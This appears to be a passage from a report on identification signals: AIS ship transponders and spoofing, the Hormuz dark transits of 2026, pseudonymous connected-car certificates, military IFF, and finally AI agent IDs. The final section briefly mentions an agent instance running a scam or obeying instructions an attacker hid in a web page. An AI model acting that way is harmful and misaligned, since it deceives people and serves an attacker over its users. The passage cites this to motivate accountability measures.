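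This differs greatly from the American exception for aircraft, under which an agency gets types of mission approved beforehand. A captain who sees armed boats approaching has no time to ask permission, so the guidelines require a record rather than prior approval. They also limit the grounds to safety and security, which excludes commercial reasons such as hiding a good fishing ground from rivals.

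A ship that switches off AIS may still be visible to governments. Most large ships on international voyages also report their position by satellite every six hours under a separate SOLAS system, Long-Range Identification and Tracking, which only governments and rescue services can read. Many fishing vessels report to their national authority through a similar closed system. Nearby ships cannot use either system to avoid collisions because they cannot read the reports, and six-hourly reports would be too infrequent anyway.

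### Why false data are easy to send

Like ADS-B messages, AIS messages carry no digital signature, and the MMSI is a number that someone programs into the equipment. For *A Security Evaluation of AIS Automated Identification System* (2014), Balduzzi, Pasta and Wilhoit built a transmitter from a software-controlled radio and showed that ordinary receivers accepted its fake ships and distress signals. They also found that some tracking websites accepted position reports over the internet, so a forger didn't need a radio. In one demonstration, they made a fake ship appear to follow a course in the Mediterranean that spelled a word.

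The IMO's 2024 standards, which apply to equipment installed from 2029, address tampering on board. Only an authorised agent of the manufacturer will be able to change the IMO number, the set will broadcast a unique equipment number, and a security mechanism must detect attempts to disable it. These measures should make it harder for a crew to give its own ship a new identity. They will do little against someone who transmits from a different device, because the standards do not require a signature that other ships could verify, and a forger can copy an equipment number as easily as a name.

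Switching off a transponder, sending false data about one's own ship and sending false data about another ship need separate treatment. Better equipment on board can reduce the first two, but a ship's own transponder can't stop someone else from using the ship's name.

### A silent frigate in the Hjeltefjord

At 4:01 a.m. on November 8, 2018, the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad* collided with the loaded oil tanker *Sola TS* outside an oil terminal near Bergen. The frigate had 137 people on board and the tanker had 24. Seven of the frigate's crew had minor injuries, and the frigate ran aground and later sank. The Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Part One Report on the Collision on 8 November 2018* (2019) examines the lead-up to the collision.

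The frigate's AIS could transmit normally, only receive, or send an encrypted signal. The Norwegian navy's priorities changed in 2014, and it made receive-only the normal setting as the security situation worsened. Officers were to transmit openly when they judged that safe navigation required it. On this voyage the frigate was also part of a NATO force whose instructions called for receive-only. The frigate had last transmitted the evening before.

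At 2:38 the frigate's officer of the watch telephoned the traffic centre at Fedje, which monitors ships in the area, and described the planned route. The operator logged the call and saw a radar echo that he took to be the frigate. But when the frigate entered the area at 2:50, he did not mark the echo for tracking, although he normally would have. If its AIS had been on, the frigate's name, course and speed would have appeared on his screen anyway. Instead, the centre's only record of the frigate's identity was the log entry, and over the next 71 minutes the centre lost track of the ship.

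In the last minutes, the pilot on the tanker saw a ship approaching and asked the centre what it was, but the operator could not say at first. By the time the pilot had a name to call on the radio, little time was left to turn either ship.

The traffic centre already had equipment that would probably have prevented this confusion. In 2015 the coastal administration had installed a receiver for the navy's encrypted signal, with the correct key. But its discussions with the navy faded in 2016 before they had agreed on any procedures, and hardly anyone knew the receiver was there. AIBN thought it highly likely that the centre's system would have displayed the frigate if the frigate's crew had chosen the encrypted mode. The tanker could not have decoded that signal, so its crew would still have depended on the centre for a warning.

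The frigate was not transmitting AIS signals, but this was only one cause of the accident. Its crew could receive other ships' AIS signals, but they made little use of AIS or radar and mistook the tanker's bright deck lights for a stationary object. The average age on the bridge was 22, two of the bridge team were in training, and the automatic warnings for ships they were not tracking were off because they produce too many alarms near land. The tanker's deck lights hid its navigation lights, and the tanker's crew had not plotted the frigate on radar.

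AIBN criticised the navy for going silent "without compensatory safety measures" among ships that relied largely on AIS. Three of its 15 recommendations followed from this: to introduce such measures, to agree how traffic centres would use the encrypted signal, and to weigh safety against operational needs when setting the policy. AIBN did not ask the navy to transmit openly at all times. A silent ship can compensate by posting more experienced lookouts, slowing down or having the traffic centre follow it continuously, but someone has to decide which of these to use before the ship sails.

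A year earlier, in the summer of 2017, the US Navy destroyers *Fitzgerald* and *John S. McCain* collided with merchant ships in separate accidents that killed 17 sailors. American warships had generally kept their AIS transmitters off. That September Admiral John Richardson, then head of the Navy, told senators that the Navy had held a distorted view of operational security and that its ships would now transmit in heavily trafficked waters. Poor seamanship and confusion over the steering controls explain far more of the two accidents than AIS does, so it is hard to say what the change would have prevented. But it gave away little, because dozens of ships can already see a destroyer in a busy strait. A warship can also transmit under a generic label, which is enough for others to avoid it.

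### Lying about oneself

Switching off a ship's transponder to evade sanctions leaves a gap in its track, which looks suspicious to banks and insurers if it occurs near a forbidden port. Broadcasting false positions instead makes the trip look like an ordinary voyage. *Fake Signals and American Insurance* (New York Times, 2023) describes how the tanker *Cathay Phoenix* reported a position off Japan while satellite images showed it at the Russian oil terminal of Kozmino. An insurer that checked only the AIS record would have seen no visit to Russia. At the time, Western companies could insure shipments of Russian crude only if the oil sold at or below $60 a barrel, and oil from Kozmino was selling for more.

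Ships can also sail under false flags. United Kingdom Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO) is a naval office that takes reports from merchant ships in and around the Gulf. Its *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) includes a list of 18 ships that had crossed the Strait of Hormuz with AIS on, and marks four of the flags as false: Senegal, Mali, Madagascar and Nicaragua. A ship with a false flag has no government that will inspect it, and anyone it harms has no registry to complain to. Its AIS position can still be accurate, so checking that position by radar would not reveal the false flag.

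### Lying about others

In 2021 Bjorn Bergman, an analyst with the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, found AIS tracks of warships that had never made the voyages shown. He began with Swedish naval vessels that appeared at sea when they were somewhere else. He identified features that distinguished these false messages from genuine ones, then searched the wider AIS record for them. He found matching tracks since August 2020 for about 100 warships from the United States, Russia and more than a dozen European countries. Where he could find satellite images from the right time and place, they showed empty water. One such case was a British aircraft carrier that seemed from its AIS track to be approaching the Irish Sea.

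The best-known case occurred in the Black Sea in June 2021. AIS data showed the British destroyer *Defender* and the Dutch frigate *Evertsen* leaving Odesa at night and sailing to within about two nautical miles of Sevastopol, the base of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Live harbour cameras showed both ships still tied up in Odesa. A few days later *Defender* did sail through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russian forces said they had fired warning shots. If the false track had drawn such a response, Britain would have had to prove that its ship was in port.

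Bergman did not establish who had produced the tracks. They are nevertheless the clearest case against treating an unverified signal as evidence, because the supposed sender had sent nothing. Keeping a ship's own transmitter off is no defence. It may even help the forger, since no genuine signal then contradicts the false one. (Whether a navy may lawfully give false information about its own ships is a separate question, which belongs to the law of war.)

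### Fishing vessels that switch off

Welch and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, measured how often fishing vessels disable AIS on purpose. A signal can also go missing because of poor satellite reception or a crowded radio channel, so they searched AIS records from 2017 to 2019 only for gaps of at least 12 hours, more than 50 nautical miles from shore, in places where satellites normally received the signal well. They found more than 55,000 suspected cases of disabling, which hid about 4.9 million hours of activity, up to 6% of the total for the vessels they studied.

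To separate the possible motives, the researchers built a statistical model of where disabling took place and compared it with conditions there:

- Vessels often went dark near the edges of national fishing zones, particularly disputed ones, which fits fishing without permission.
- They went dark near refrigerated cargo ships. Fishing vessels transfer their catch to these ships at sea, and an unmonitored transfer can hide where the fish came from.
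- Some disabling was in rich fishing grounds, which fits hiding from competitors. One concentration was near Alaska, where illegal fishing is not a major concern.
- Some was in waters with a risk of piracy, where the IMO's guidelines would allow it.

The model shows which motives are associated with which places, but not why a particular captain turned off the transponder. A captain near Argentina might be hiding from both the coast guard and other squid boats. The study also leaves out gaps shorter than 12 hours and everything close to shore, so the true amount of disabling is probably higher. Because motives vary, a regulator that treated every gap as evidence of crime would also punish crews who were avoiding pirates, while a general right to privacy would also protect poachers.

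### How satellites find silent ships

A steel hull returns a strong radar echo whether or not the ship is transmitting, so a coastal station or another ship can detect it out to the horizon. Radar satellites can detect ships from orbit, at night and through cloud. An analyst compares the echoes in a satellite image with the positions of all transmitting ships, worked out for the moment the image was taken. An unmatched echo is a ship that was not transmitting, and an AIS position with no echo is a sign of a false track if the ship is large enough for the radar to detect.

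*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo et al., 2024) compared satellite images of coastal waters around the world with public ship-tracking data. The images, taken from 2017 to 2021, covered more than 15% of the ocean, where over three-quarters of industrial activity takes place. One machine-learning model picked out vessels, and another estimated from their size and surroundings whether they were fishing. Between 72% and 76% of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in the tracking data, compared with 21% to 30% of transport and energy vessels.

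Those figures differ so much from the 6% reported by Welch and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Welch and colleagues studied vessels that normally transmitted and then stopped. Paolo and colleagues counted every vessel the satellites could detect, including the many that have never had AIS because no law requires it. Some of these report to their own governments through closed systems. The lack of public tracking is therefore weak evidence of illegal activity, and most of the untracked fishing vessels have probably never switched off a transponder.

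The satellite images showed that about seven in ten of the fishing vessels were in Asia and only about one in ten in Europe. Public AIS data had suggested that the two regions had similar amounts of fishing in their waters, mainly because a larger share of European boats were transmitting.

Satellite detection also has gaps, because a radar satellite may pass over the same water only every few days and often misses small wooden boats. The radar echo does not identify the ship, so identifying it usually takes a sharper photograph, a known earlier position or an inspection.

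### Hormuz in 2026

The largest test of the master's discretion has been the war between Iran and the United States, which began on February 28, 2026. The Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf, carried about 138 ships a day in 2025. In the week to August 7, UKMTO counted 39 full crossings from AIS data, about 4% of the prewar average.

Many of the remaining ships had switched off their transponders. At first, shipowners' behaviour followed the threat quite closely. *Ships Told They Can Use South Hormuz Route With Signals On* (Soon and Longley, 2026) reports that on June 20, three days after Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum, ships were advised that they could consider the southern route, near Oman, at any hour with their signals on. By mid-July the ceasefire had collapsed. Bloomberg's *Ships Transit Hormuz in Secret as US and Iran Trade Strikes* (2026) found that observable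 crossings had almost stopped, while a handful of ships were still getting through in secret.

*Great Hormuz escape* (Stephen N R, 2026) reports an August estimate by the analytics company Kpler that about 80% of traffic over two weeks was dark. The Greek-owned supertanker *Kiku*, for example, loaded crude in Qatar, switched off its AIS near Dubai on July 31 and reappeared on the far side of the strait at ten the next morning. The US military supported such night crossings and helped protect the ships. If Kpler's share also applied to the week of UKMTO's count, the 39 visible crossings would imply about 195 in all, or 28 a day.

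That is close to the American figures. In late September the Joint Maritime Information Center, a naval information service for merchant shipping, reported about 30 crossings a day in US Navy data, while independent tracking showed fewer than ten (JMIC, 2026). By mid-November the Navy's figure was about 34. The two series cover different groups of ships, so the difference between them is not an exact count of the ships that weren't transmitting. Oil traders also faced conflicting figures. The US Department of Energy put the flow through the strait at 8 to 9 million barrels a day, roughly double some estimates based on transponders.

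#### Did silence prevent attacks?

Some evidence suggests that transmitting attracted attention. JMIC wrote in its November 12 bulletin that attacks, radio calls and pressure over routes from Iran's Revolutionary Guards continued "particularly for AIS-on vessels". Iran also published a list of ships it considered non-compliant, and such a list is more useful to an attacker when the ships broadcast their names. One of two tankers hit near the strait in mid-November was on the list, according to The Maritime Executive's *Two Tankers Hit Near Strait of Hormuz, One Disabled* (2026).

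But switching off transponders did not make ships safe. A drone struck the Qatari gas tanker *Al Rekayyat* on July 7 and set its engine room on fire. The tanker had last transmitted on June 18, according to shipping data in MarineLink's *Two Vessels Struck Near Hormuz, LNG Tanker at Risk of Explosion* (2026). Stephen N R cites a New York Times count of 15 ships hit on the southern routes between the start of June and late August, when most ships there had their transponders off. JMIC described drones flying over merchant ships and close surveillance of them, so the attackers had other ways to find a target. A large tanker is also hard to hide in the strait, which is only about 20 nautical miles wide at its narrowest.

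A proper test would compare the share of silent ships that were hit with the share of transmitting ships. JMIC had recorded 181 incidents across the region between March 1 and November 12, but its published totals do not separate silent ships from transmitting ones. Even a lower rate of attack on silent ships would not show that switching off AIS was the reason, because those ships also tended to have American protection and to keep close to Oman. The totals are also probably too low. The IMO warned that ships in "shadow fleets", which operate outside normal insurance and inspection, tend not to report attacks (Shehadi, 2026, *Attacks on ships in Strait of Hormuz*).

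Switching off AIS probably made it harder to pick out a particular ship from a distance, but helped much less once a drone was overhead. Sharma (2026) similarly argues in *Dark Transits in Hormuz* that switching off AIS removes the easiest public means of identification, but radar and satellites still detect the ship.

#### The risk of collision

Switching off AIS made collisions more likely for several reasons. Before the war, ships used a traffic separation scheme that kept inbound and outbound ships in separate lanes. In UKMTO's August figures, no outbound ship used it. Twelve took a northern route near Iran and six took a southern one near Oman. On the southern route, large tankers without AIS were passing one another at night close to the coast.

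Jamming also made AIS data less reliable for the ships that did transmit. AIS takes its position from satellite navigation, so when someone jams or falsifies those signals, a ship may unintentionally broadcast a wrong position or none at all. According to *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026), jamming affected up to 1,000 ships a day in November, and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation. A receiver cannot easily tell whether a ship's false position comes from interference or from a crew that falsified it deliberately.

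How much the risk rose is uncertain, because near misses between silent ships leave little public record. A collision the year before gives some idea of the danger. In June 2025, during an earlier conflict and heavy interference with satellite navigation, the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided near the strait and caught fire. The authorities in the United Arab Emirates attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement, so the role of the interference is unclear. A navy that organises silent crossings can reduce the danger by spacing the ships out and telling each one about the others, thereby sharing information with a few trusted parties while withholding it from the public.

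#### When the same silence looks guilty

Captains leaving Hormuz then entered the Gulf of Oman, where the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports. By November 11 it had turned back nearly 150 commercial ships and disabled five. JMIC told captains there to answer military calls promptly and keep AIS on unless a security threat prevented it. A tanker might switch off AIS to avoid an Iranian drone, then need to switch it back on a few hours later so that an American warship would not mistake it for a blockade runner.

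The ships that carried Gulf oil out under American protection switched off AIS and moved oil from ship to ship, as Iran's own tankers had done for years to avoid sanctions. In both cases, an outside observer would have seen a track stop, one tanker alongside another, and a track start again. For Sharma, the important question is whether a captain can later prove that AIS was off for security and not concealment. The logbook entry that the IMO's guidelines call for helps, but a smuggler can write one too. Orders from a naval escort, a warning issued that day and a track that resumes straight after the danger area are harder to fake.

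### Why an unchecked signal punishes the honest

If a coast guard relies on AIS alone to protect a closed fishing area, it can easily catch only the boats that enter with their transponders on. The fines then fall mainly on boats that strayed in by mistake or did not think to hide. Law-abiding crews are also at a disadvantage, because rivals can follow their signals to the best fishing grounds.

The incentive is easy to work out. Let F be the fine for illegal fishing, and let p₁ and p₀ be the chances of being caught with AIS on and off. P is the penalty for switching off without good reason, and d the chance that the authority can prove it. For a boat that means to fish illegally, silence pays when

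(p₁ − p₀)F > dP

In a hypothetical case, a poacher faces a $500,000 fine and has a 40% chance of being caught with AIS on and a 5% chance with it off. Switching AIS off lowers the expected fine by $175,000. If the penalty for switching off is $50,000 but the authority can prove only one case in ten, because the crew can always blame bad reception, the expected penalty is only $5,000.

| Invented figures | AIS alone | AIS with radar and satellite images |
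|---|---|---|
| Chance of being caught with AIS off | 5% | 35% |
| Chance of proving deliberate silence | 10% | 60% |
| Expected fines avoided by silence | $175,000 | $25,000 |
| Expected penalty for silence | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| Net gain from silence | $170,000 | −$5,000 |

Raising the penalty alone would not work well. With a one in ten chance of proof, the penalty would have to exceed $1.75 million to make switching off the transponder unprofitable, and a court would be reluctant to impose that on a crew whose transponder might have failed. Independent detection can reduce the gain from going silent, because a patrol boat can go to a radar echo that has no matching AIS signal. It can also raise the chance of proof, because an image of the vessel in a place with good reception makes the crew's excuse harder to believe.

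The same check protects honest senders from forgery. Harbour cameras cleared *Defender* and *Evertsen* within days, and satellite images did the same for the carrier. A ship named on a false track can produce its own logs, but its accusers have little reason to trust them and are more likely to believe a photograph taken by someone else.

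## Connected cars and military IFF: signals that conceal who is sending

ADS-B and AIS reveal the sender's identity to everyone in range. Connected cars and military aircraft use signals that give receivers the information they need while hiding the sender from most observers. A driver who may have to brake needs the position and speed of the car ahead, not its owner's name. Anyone can read the car's message, but the car keeps changing the identifier it sends. A warship needs to know that an approaching jet is friendly without helping an enemy find the jet, so the jet's transponder uses encryption that lets only its own side get an answer from it.

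### The basic safety message

A connected car broadcasts the time and its position, speed, heading and recent path in a *basic safety message* up to ten times a second. A car that receives the message works out whether the two are likely to collide and, if so, warns its driver, for example when a lorry hides a car that is braking hard from both the driver and any camera.

*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the security design that a group of carmakers developed with the US Department of Transportation. At that stage, messages between cars could trigger a warning but could not apply the brakes. A risk assessment found that the main danger was forged messages causing false warnings, which would annoy drivers and lead them to switch the equipment off. A warning depends on both cars taking part, so the system would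 fail if too many drivers switched it off.

Every message therefore carries a digital signature that any other car must be able to check. The Security Credential Management System (SCMS) gives each car a large supply of temporary certificates. A single permanent certificate would be simpler, but anyone with a few receivers could then use it to follow the car for years, as they can follow an aircraft by its permanent address.

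### Enrolment and pseudonym certificates

Before a car's radio unit goes into service, an enrolment authority confirms that the model is certified and issues an enrolment certificate. The unit never broadcasts this certificate and presents it only when applying for the *pseudonym certificates* it will use on the road. A pseudonym certificate contains a public key, a period of validity and an authority's signature, but no name or number plate.

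Each car gets at least 20 pseudonym certificates for each week, all valid for the whole week. It can store one to three years' supply, because many cars seldom connect to the system. The car switches to a different certificate every five minutes or so. An earlier American trial used a new certificate for every five minutes of the year, or 105,120 per car. More than 95% of those would have gone unused, since the average American commutes for less than an hour a day.

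A car that receives 20 signing certificates a week gets only 1,040 a year, but a hacked car can use a week's supply to sign messages as 20 different cars at once. This *Sybil attack* could make an empty road look jammed. *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) proposes that roadside units look for such attacks by examining signed records of the routes cars have supposedly taken.

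Anyone who knew which 20 certificates belonged to one car could track it, so the SCMS divides the work among separate organisations.

| Organisation | What it knows | What it cannot see alone |
|---|---|---|
| Location proxy | The car's network address | The contents of the request |
| Registration authority | Which enrolled unit asked for certificates | The contents of the certificates |
| Pseudonym certificate authority | The contents of each certificate | Which car gets it, or which certificates go together |
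| Each of two linkage authorities | Half of the value that ties a car's certificates together | The other half |
| Misbehaviour authority | Reports of suspicious messages | Whether two reports concern the same car |

The registration authority splits each car's request into requests for single certificates and shuffles them with other cars' requests before passing them on. The test version shuffled requests in batches of 10,000 or a day's worth, whichever came first. The pseudonym certificate authority encrypts each finished certificate so that only the car that requested it can open it.

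A method called *butterfly keys* spares the car from creating and uploading thousands of keys. The car picks a secret number a and sends the registration authority A = aG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Calculating A from a is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to calculate a from A on an ordinary computer. For certificate number i, the registration authority computes A + f(i)G, using a function f that the car supplied. The certificate authority then adds a random number c of its own:

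public key = A + f(i)G + cG
private key = a + f(i) + c

Only the car has a, so only the car can compute the private key. The registration authority doesn't know c, so it can't recognise the finished public key when the car later broadcasts it.

### How a receiver checks a message

The receiving car uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature on the message. It then checks the authority's signature on the certificate, and repeats this for each higher authority up to a root authority it already trusts. It also checks that the certificate is valid that week and does not match any entry on the list of revoked cars. The sender signs the message and the certificate together, so an attacker cannot attach a different certificate to someone else's message.

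A valid signature shows that an approved unit sent the message and that nobody altered it. ADS-B and AIS offer neither assurance. The contents of a signed message can still be wrong, because a unit with a faulty satellite receiver will sign incorrect positions. The receiving car therefore also has to check whether the reported movement is plausible.

### One week of commuting

Suppose a driver commutes 25 minutes each way, five days a week, in a car that changes certificate every five minutes. On Monday morning the car uses five certificates and sends 3,000 messages under each. Someone has placed one receiver near the driver's home and another outside the office, each with a range of 100 metres.

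At 50 kilometres an hour, the car is in range of the first receiver for about 14 seconds. The observer receives about 140 messages and can reconstruct that stretch of the drive almost exactly. The second receiver, outside the office, picks up the fifth certificate, which has nothing visible in common with the first. But if the car changes certificate within range of a receiver, the observer can tell it is the same car, because the next message comes a tenth of a second later from a point 1.4 metres further along the road.

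Ten commutes take up 50 five-minute periods, and the car has only 20 certificates, so it uses each one two or three times. Brecht and colleagues accept that an observer can link reused certificates within a week. How much this reveals depends on the order in which the car uses them. If it uses them in a fixed order, the home receiver in this example picks up certificates 1, 10, 11 and 20, and the office receiver picks up 5, 6, 15 and 16. The observer learns that the same car keeps returning to each place, but not that one car visits both. If the car chooses at random, there is about a 99% chance that at least one certificate turns up at both places during the week. The following Monday the car switches to 20 new certificates, so the observer has to start over.

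### Excluding a car without naming it

A faulty or hacked car has to lose its right to send trusted messages, but listing all its certificates separately would make the list enormous. The linkage authorities solve this problem. Each picks a random secret seed for the car and runs it through a one-way function every week:

seed for week i = H(seed for week i − 1)

Anyone with this week's seed can calculate next week's, but not last week's. Each linkage authority uses its seed to derive a value for each of the car's certificates. The certificate authority combines the two values by exclusive-or and puts the result in the certificate. Nobody can predict that result from one of the values alone.

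Suppose a car reports its position three metres to the left of where it really is, so that oncoming drivers get collision warnings. Removing it takes several steps:

1. Other cars send copies of the suspicious messages to the misbehaviour authority.
2. The misbehaviour authority asks the certificate authority for the encrypted linkage data, then asks one linkage authority whether two reports concern the same car. The answer can be a plain yes or no.
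3. If the car is at fault, the registration authority blocks its enrolment certificate from getting new pseudonyms, without telling the misbehaviour authority which certificate it blocked.
4. Both linkage authorities hand over the car's seeds for the current week, and the misbehaviour authority publishes them.

Every other car can then calculate the excluded car's linkage values from that week on and ignore its messages. If either linkage authority refuses, other cars cannot use the published list to identify the excluded car's certificates. Unlike identity escrow, this process lets the authorities exclude a car without anyone needing the owner's name.

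An excluded car loses its privacy. Anyone who has recorded its messages since the start of that week can link them, and can keep tracking the car if it continues to transmit. A mistaken exclusion also cannot be reversed quickly, because the unit has to go through the initial set-up again.

### Linking pseudonyms from movement

A car can't hide its position, since the purpose of its messages is to report it. Wiedersheim, Ma and colleagues (2010), in *Privacy in Inter-Vehicular Networks*, tested how much this weakens the protection that changing pseudonyms gives. They simulated up to 250 cars in one square kilometre of central Boston for 1,000 seconds and assumed an attacker who received every message. Their program predicted each car's next position from its last position and speed, then assigned the car the message that best fitted the prediction.

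Even when cars used a new pseudonym for every message, the program followed the average car for about 800 of the 1,000 seconds, falling to about 700 in dense traffic. It made most of its errors at junctions, where paths cross. When cars kept each pseudonym for ten seconds and only 20% of cars had the equipment, it tracked them almost perfectly. Random position errors of one or two metres stopped the program from tracking cars reliably, but they would also make cars appear to be in the wrong lane and make most of the safety warnings useless.

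Few attackers can listen everywhere. In *How well can your car be tracked*, Escher, Sontowski and colleagues (2021) simulated a day of traffic in Luxembourg, with more than 214,000 cars following the pseudonym rules recommended for Europe. The simulated attacker had receivers at 200 junctions and tried to match cars leaving one listening area with cars later entering another under a new pseudonym. Using position and time alone, the attacker got 12% of the matches right, but adding the car's length and width, which European messages also include, raised this to 71%.

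The attacker followed 83% of the observed cars from their first sighting to their last. That figure overstates the attacker's ability to link pseudonyms, because about two in five of the observed cars never changed pseudonym out of the attacker's sight. The attacker linked the whole observed journey for about 71% of the rest. Rounding each car's reported size up to one of a few standard sizes would probably remove much of the attacker's advantage, with little effect on the warnings.

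*A survey on pseudonym changing strategies for Vehicular Ad-Hoc Networks* (2017) reports similar findings from real roads. In an experiment by Petit and colleagues, tracking succeeded 40% of the time with two listening stations and 90% with eight. Pseudonyms therefore protect drivers fairly well against a neighbour with one receiver, but much less against a city with receivers in its traffic lights. *Cooperative Location Privacy in Vehicular Networks* (2020) discusses adding decoy pseudonyms, which other cars ignore but an eavesdropper must try to rule out.

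### Deployment in 2026

The United States proposed in January 2017 to require these messages in new cars but never adopted the rule. By 2024, expectations had fallen. One of the government's goals was for just two carmakers to commit to the equipment by the 2028 model year, according to RCR Wireless' *DoT releases national V2X plan*. Atlanta opened the country's first "Day One Deployment District" in 2025, according to 5GAA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). 5GAA, an industry association for carmakers, telecoms companies and technology firms, lists credential management among the obstacles to a full rollout.

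China has many more equipped cars. 范 (2026) reported in *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* that 344,000 passenger cars sold there in the first half of 2026, 4.03% of the total, had the equipment factory-installed. The standards had been voluntary, and carmakers were reluctant to pay for equipment that attracts fewer buyers than a big screen. A draft standard from July would make the equipment compulsory in new commercial vehicles, and an unnamed industry source said work had begun on a mandatory standard for vehicles more generally.

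India may go further. Autocar India's *MoRTH proposes mandatory V2V communication systems from October 2028* (2026) reports that in August the country's transport ministry proposed requiring the equipment in all new vehicles, including two-wheelers, from October 2028.

Voluntary adoption is slow because the first buyers get very little benefit. If 4% of cars had the equipment, both cars would have it in only 0.16% of encounters, or about one in 600. Early buyers are also the easiest to track. In the Boston simulation, when only 10 or 20% of cars were transmitting, the program followed cars for more than 900 of the 1,000 seconds. A mandate would improve both safety and privacy by surrounding each car with others that send the same kind of message.

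### Challenge and reply in military IFF

In an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a ship, aircraft or missile battery sends a coded radio challenge, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft recognises the code and replies. *Mode 5*, the current version used by the United States and its NATO allies, sends challenges at 1,030 megahertz and receives replies at 1,090 megahertz, the same frequencies as civil air traffic radar, according to the defence magazine Armada International.

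Without encryption, an enemy could copy the IFF reply and pass as a friend, or send its own challenges and aim at whatever answered. If the challenge and the reply both depend on a secret key, the enemy can't compose a valid version of either. The codes also have to keep changing, or the enemy could record one and play it back.

According to the manufacturer RTX, Mode 5 can carry encrypted codes for an aircraft's country and individual platform number. Friendly forces with the key can therefore identify the aircraft, whereas a car's pseudonym hides the car's identity from everyone on the road.

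Mode 5 also limits a crew's freedom to stay silent. *Mark XIIA IFF*, from the Pentagon's weapons-testing office (DOT&E), describes a "lethal interrogation", a last challenge that a shooter sends before firing. A friendly transponder answers it even in standby, so a crew can stay silent for most of a mission and still identify itself to a friend who is about to shoot. An enemy can't easily exploit this exception, because sending the challenge also requires the key.

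### Why a missing reply does not prove hostility

A valid Mode 5 reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the aircraft may be an airliner, which has no Mode 5 equipment, or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or an expired key. DOT&E therefore calls Mode 5 one component of combat identification, which also uses other information about the target.

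How much silence shows depends on who else is in the sky. Let f be the share of military aircraft nearby that are friendly and m the share of friendly aircraft that fail to reply. If no enemy can produce a valid reply, then

share of silent aircraft that are friendly = fm / (fm + 1 − f)

Suppose 2% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, a figure invented for illustration. If half the aircraft are friendly, about 2% of the silent ones are friends. If 99% are friendly, as they might be around a carrier whose own jets are returning, that share rises to about 66%. A rule of firing at any aircraft that does not reply would therefore be most dangerous near one's own fleet.

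On the night of December 22, 2024, the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired on two F/A-18 Super Hornets belonging to the aircraft carrier it was protecting. The ships had been in the Red Sea for a week and had first attacked Houthi targets in Yemen a few hours earlier. The Houthis had answered with drones and missiles sooner than the crew expected, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., during the carrier's flight operations, *Gettysburg* launched one missile at each jet. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that one missile hit its target, whose crew ejected and survived, that the other missed, and that the cruiser targeted a third jet but did not fire.

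Investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. The U.S. Navy attributed the misidentification to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a crew that did not challenge the decision forcefully enough. None of these causes involves cryptography, so the case is poor evidence of a flaw in Mode 5. It does show that a secure way to recognise friends is not enough, since the cruiser's crew still mistook jets from their own navy and strike group for enemies.

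### Keys, central authorities and outsiders

Supplying the keys takes substantial resources in both systems. At full size, the SCMS would issue about 300 billion certificates a year for 300 million vehicles, while the largest comparable system, for bank cards, issued fewer than ten billion. Storage for the list of excluded cars is another constraint. Brecht and colleagues assume that every car can store at least 10,000 entries, or about 400 kilobytes. Excluding one car in a thousand from a fleet of 250 million would require 250,000 entries. Some cars would then have to keep only the most relevant entries, such as those for their own region, and might trust an excluded car from elsewhere.

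Anonymous credentials prove that a sender belongs to an approved group without showing which member it is. They could reduce the need for stored certificates, but they would not stop anyone from tracking a car by its movements. Butterfly keys will need replacing before large quantum computers arrive, because those computers could calculate the private key a from the public key A.

Military IFF uses fewer keys than connected cars do, but each one matters more because an enemy who captures a transponder with working keys can pass as a friend until the keys change. Allies also have to change equipment together. The American military first asked for a replacement for Mode 4 in 1995, and NATO agreed to adopt Mode 5 in 2002. RTX dates the end of new Mode 4 keys to June 2020, 25 years after the original request. An aircraft that had not converted by then could not have identified itself as friendly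 once its last keys expired.

Both systems rely on central authorities. The FAA alone holds the record linking its temporary addresses to aircraft, while the SCMS divides such knowledge among several organisations. China's identity layer for AI agents also divides knowledge, between two agencies. The separation in the SCMS lasts only as long as the organisations maintain it. A government that could give orders to both the registration and certificate authorities could work out which pseudonyms belong to which enrolled unit. *Towards Deploying a Scalable & Robust Vehicular Identity and Credential Management Infrastructure* (2016) argues that even without such orders, the organisation that forwards a car's requests can use their destination and timing to guess which pseudonyms the car received. Shuffling makes this harder, but only if enough other cars make requests at the same time.

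Outsiders get little from either system. A cyclist, or the driver of an older car, neither sends nor receives the safety message, and may be in more danger once other drivers rely on warnings. Anyone can buy a receiver for the car messages, but airline pilots cannot get the keys to Mode 5, so a military aircraft that uses only Mode 5 is no easier for them to avoid than a silent one. Armed forces that fly among airliners still have to either send a civil signal also or give their positions to a controller who can keep military and civil aircraft apart.

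## Proposals for AI agent IDs

A car's pseudonym and a jet's transponder code each belong to a physical machine, but a company can start a thousand copies of the same AI agent, give each a different task and delete them all within a day. Anyone designing IDs for agents therefore has to decide whether an ID should refer to the model, the operator, the customer or a single copy working on a single task.

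### What an agent ID identifies

In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed giving an ID to each *instance* of an AI system. An instance is one user's continuous history with the system, so two chat sessions with the same model are two instances. They chose this level because instances of one model can behave very differently, and an ID for the model would not distinguish between them. For example, one instance might be booking a holiday while another runs a scam and a third follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page.

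Existing labels don't reliably identify an AI agent across services. An access key identifies a customer to one service, so a second service cannot use it to recognise the same agent. An internet address can change, and many users may share it. A program can also give any name in its requests, including another program's.

The proposed ID has two parts. The *identifier* is a unique string, half of which refers to the AI system and half to the instance. The *attributes* are any information linked to that string, such as past incidents, test results, the agent's current instructions, or its relationship to other agents. Chan and colleagues suggest that operators start with the system's published documentation, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created.

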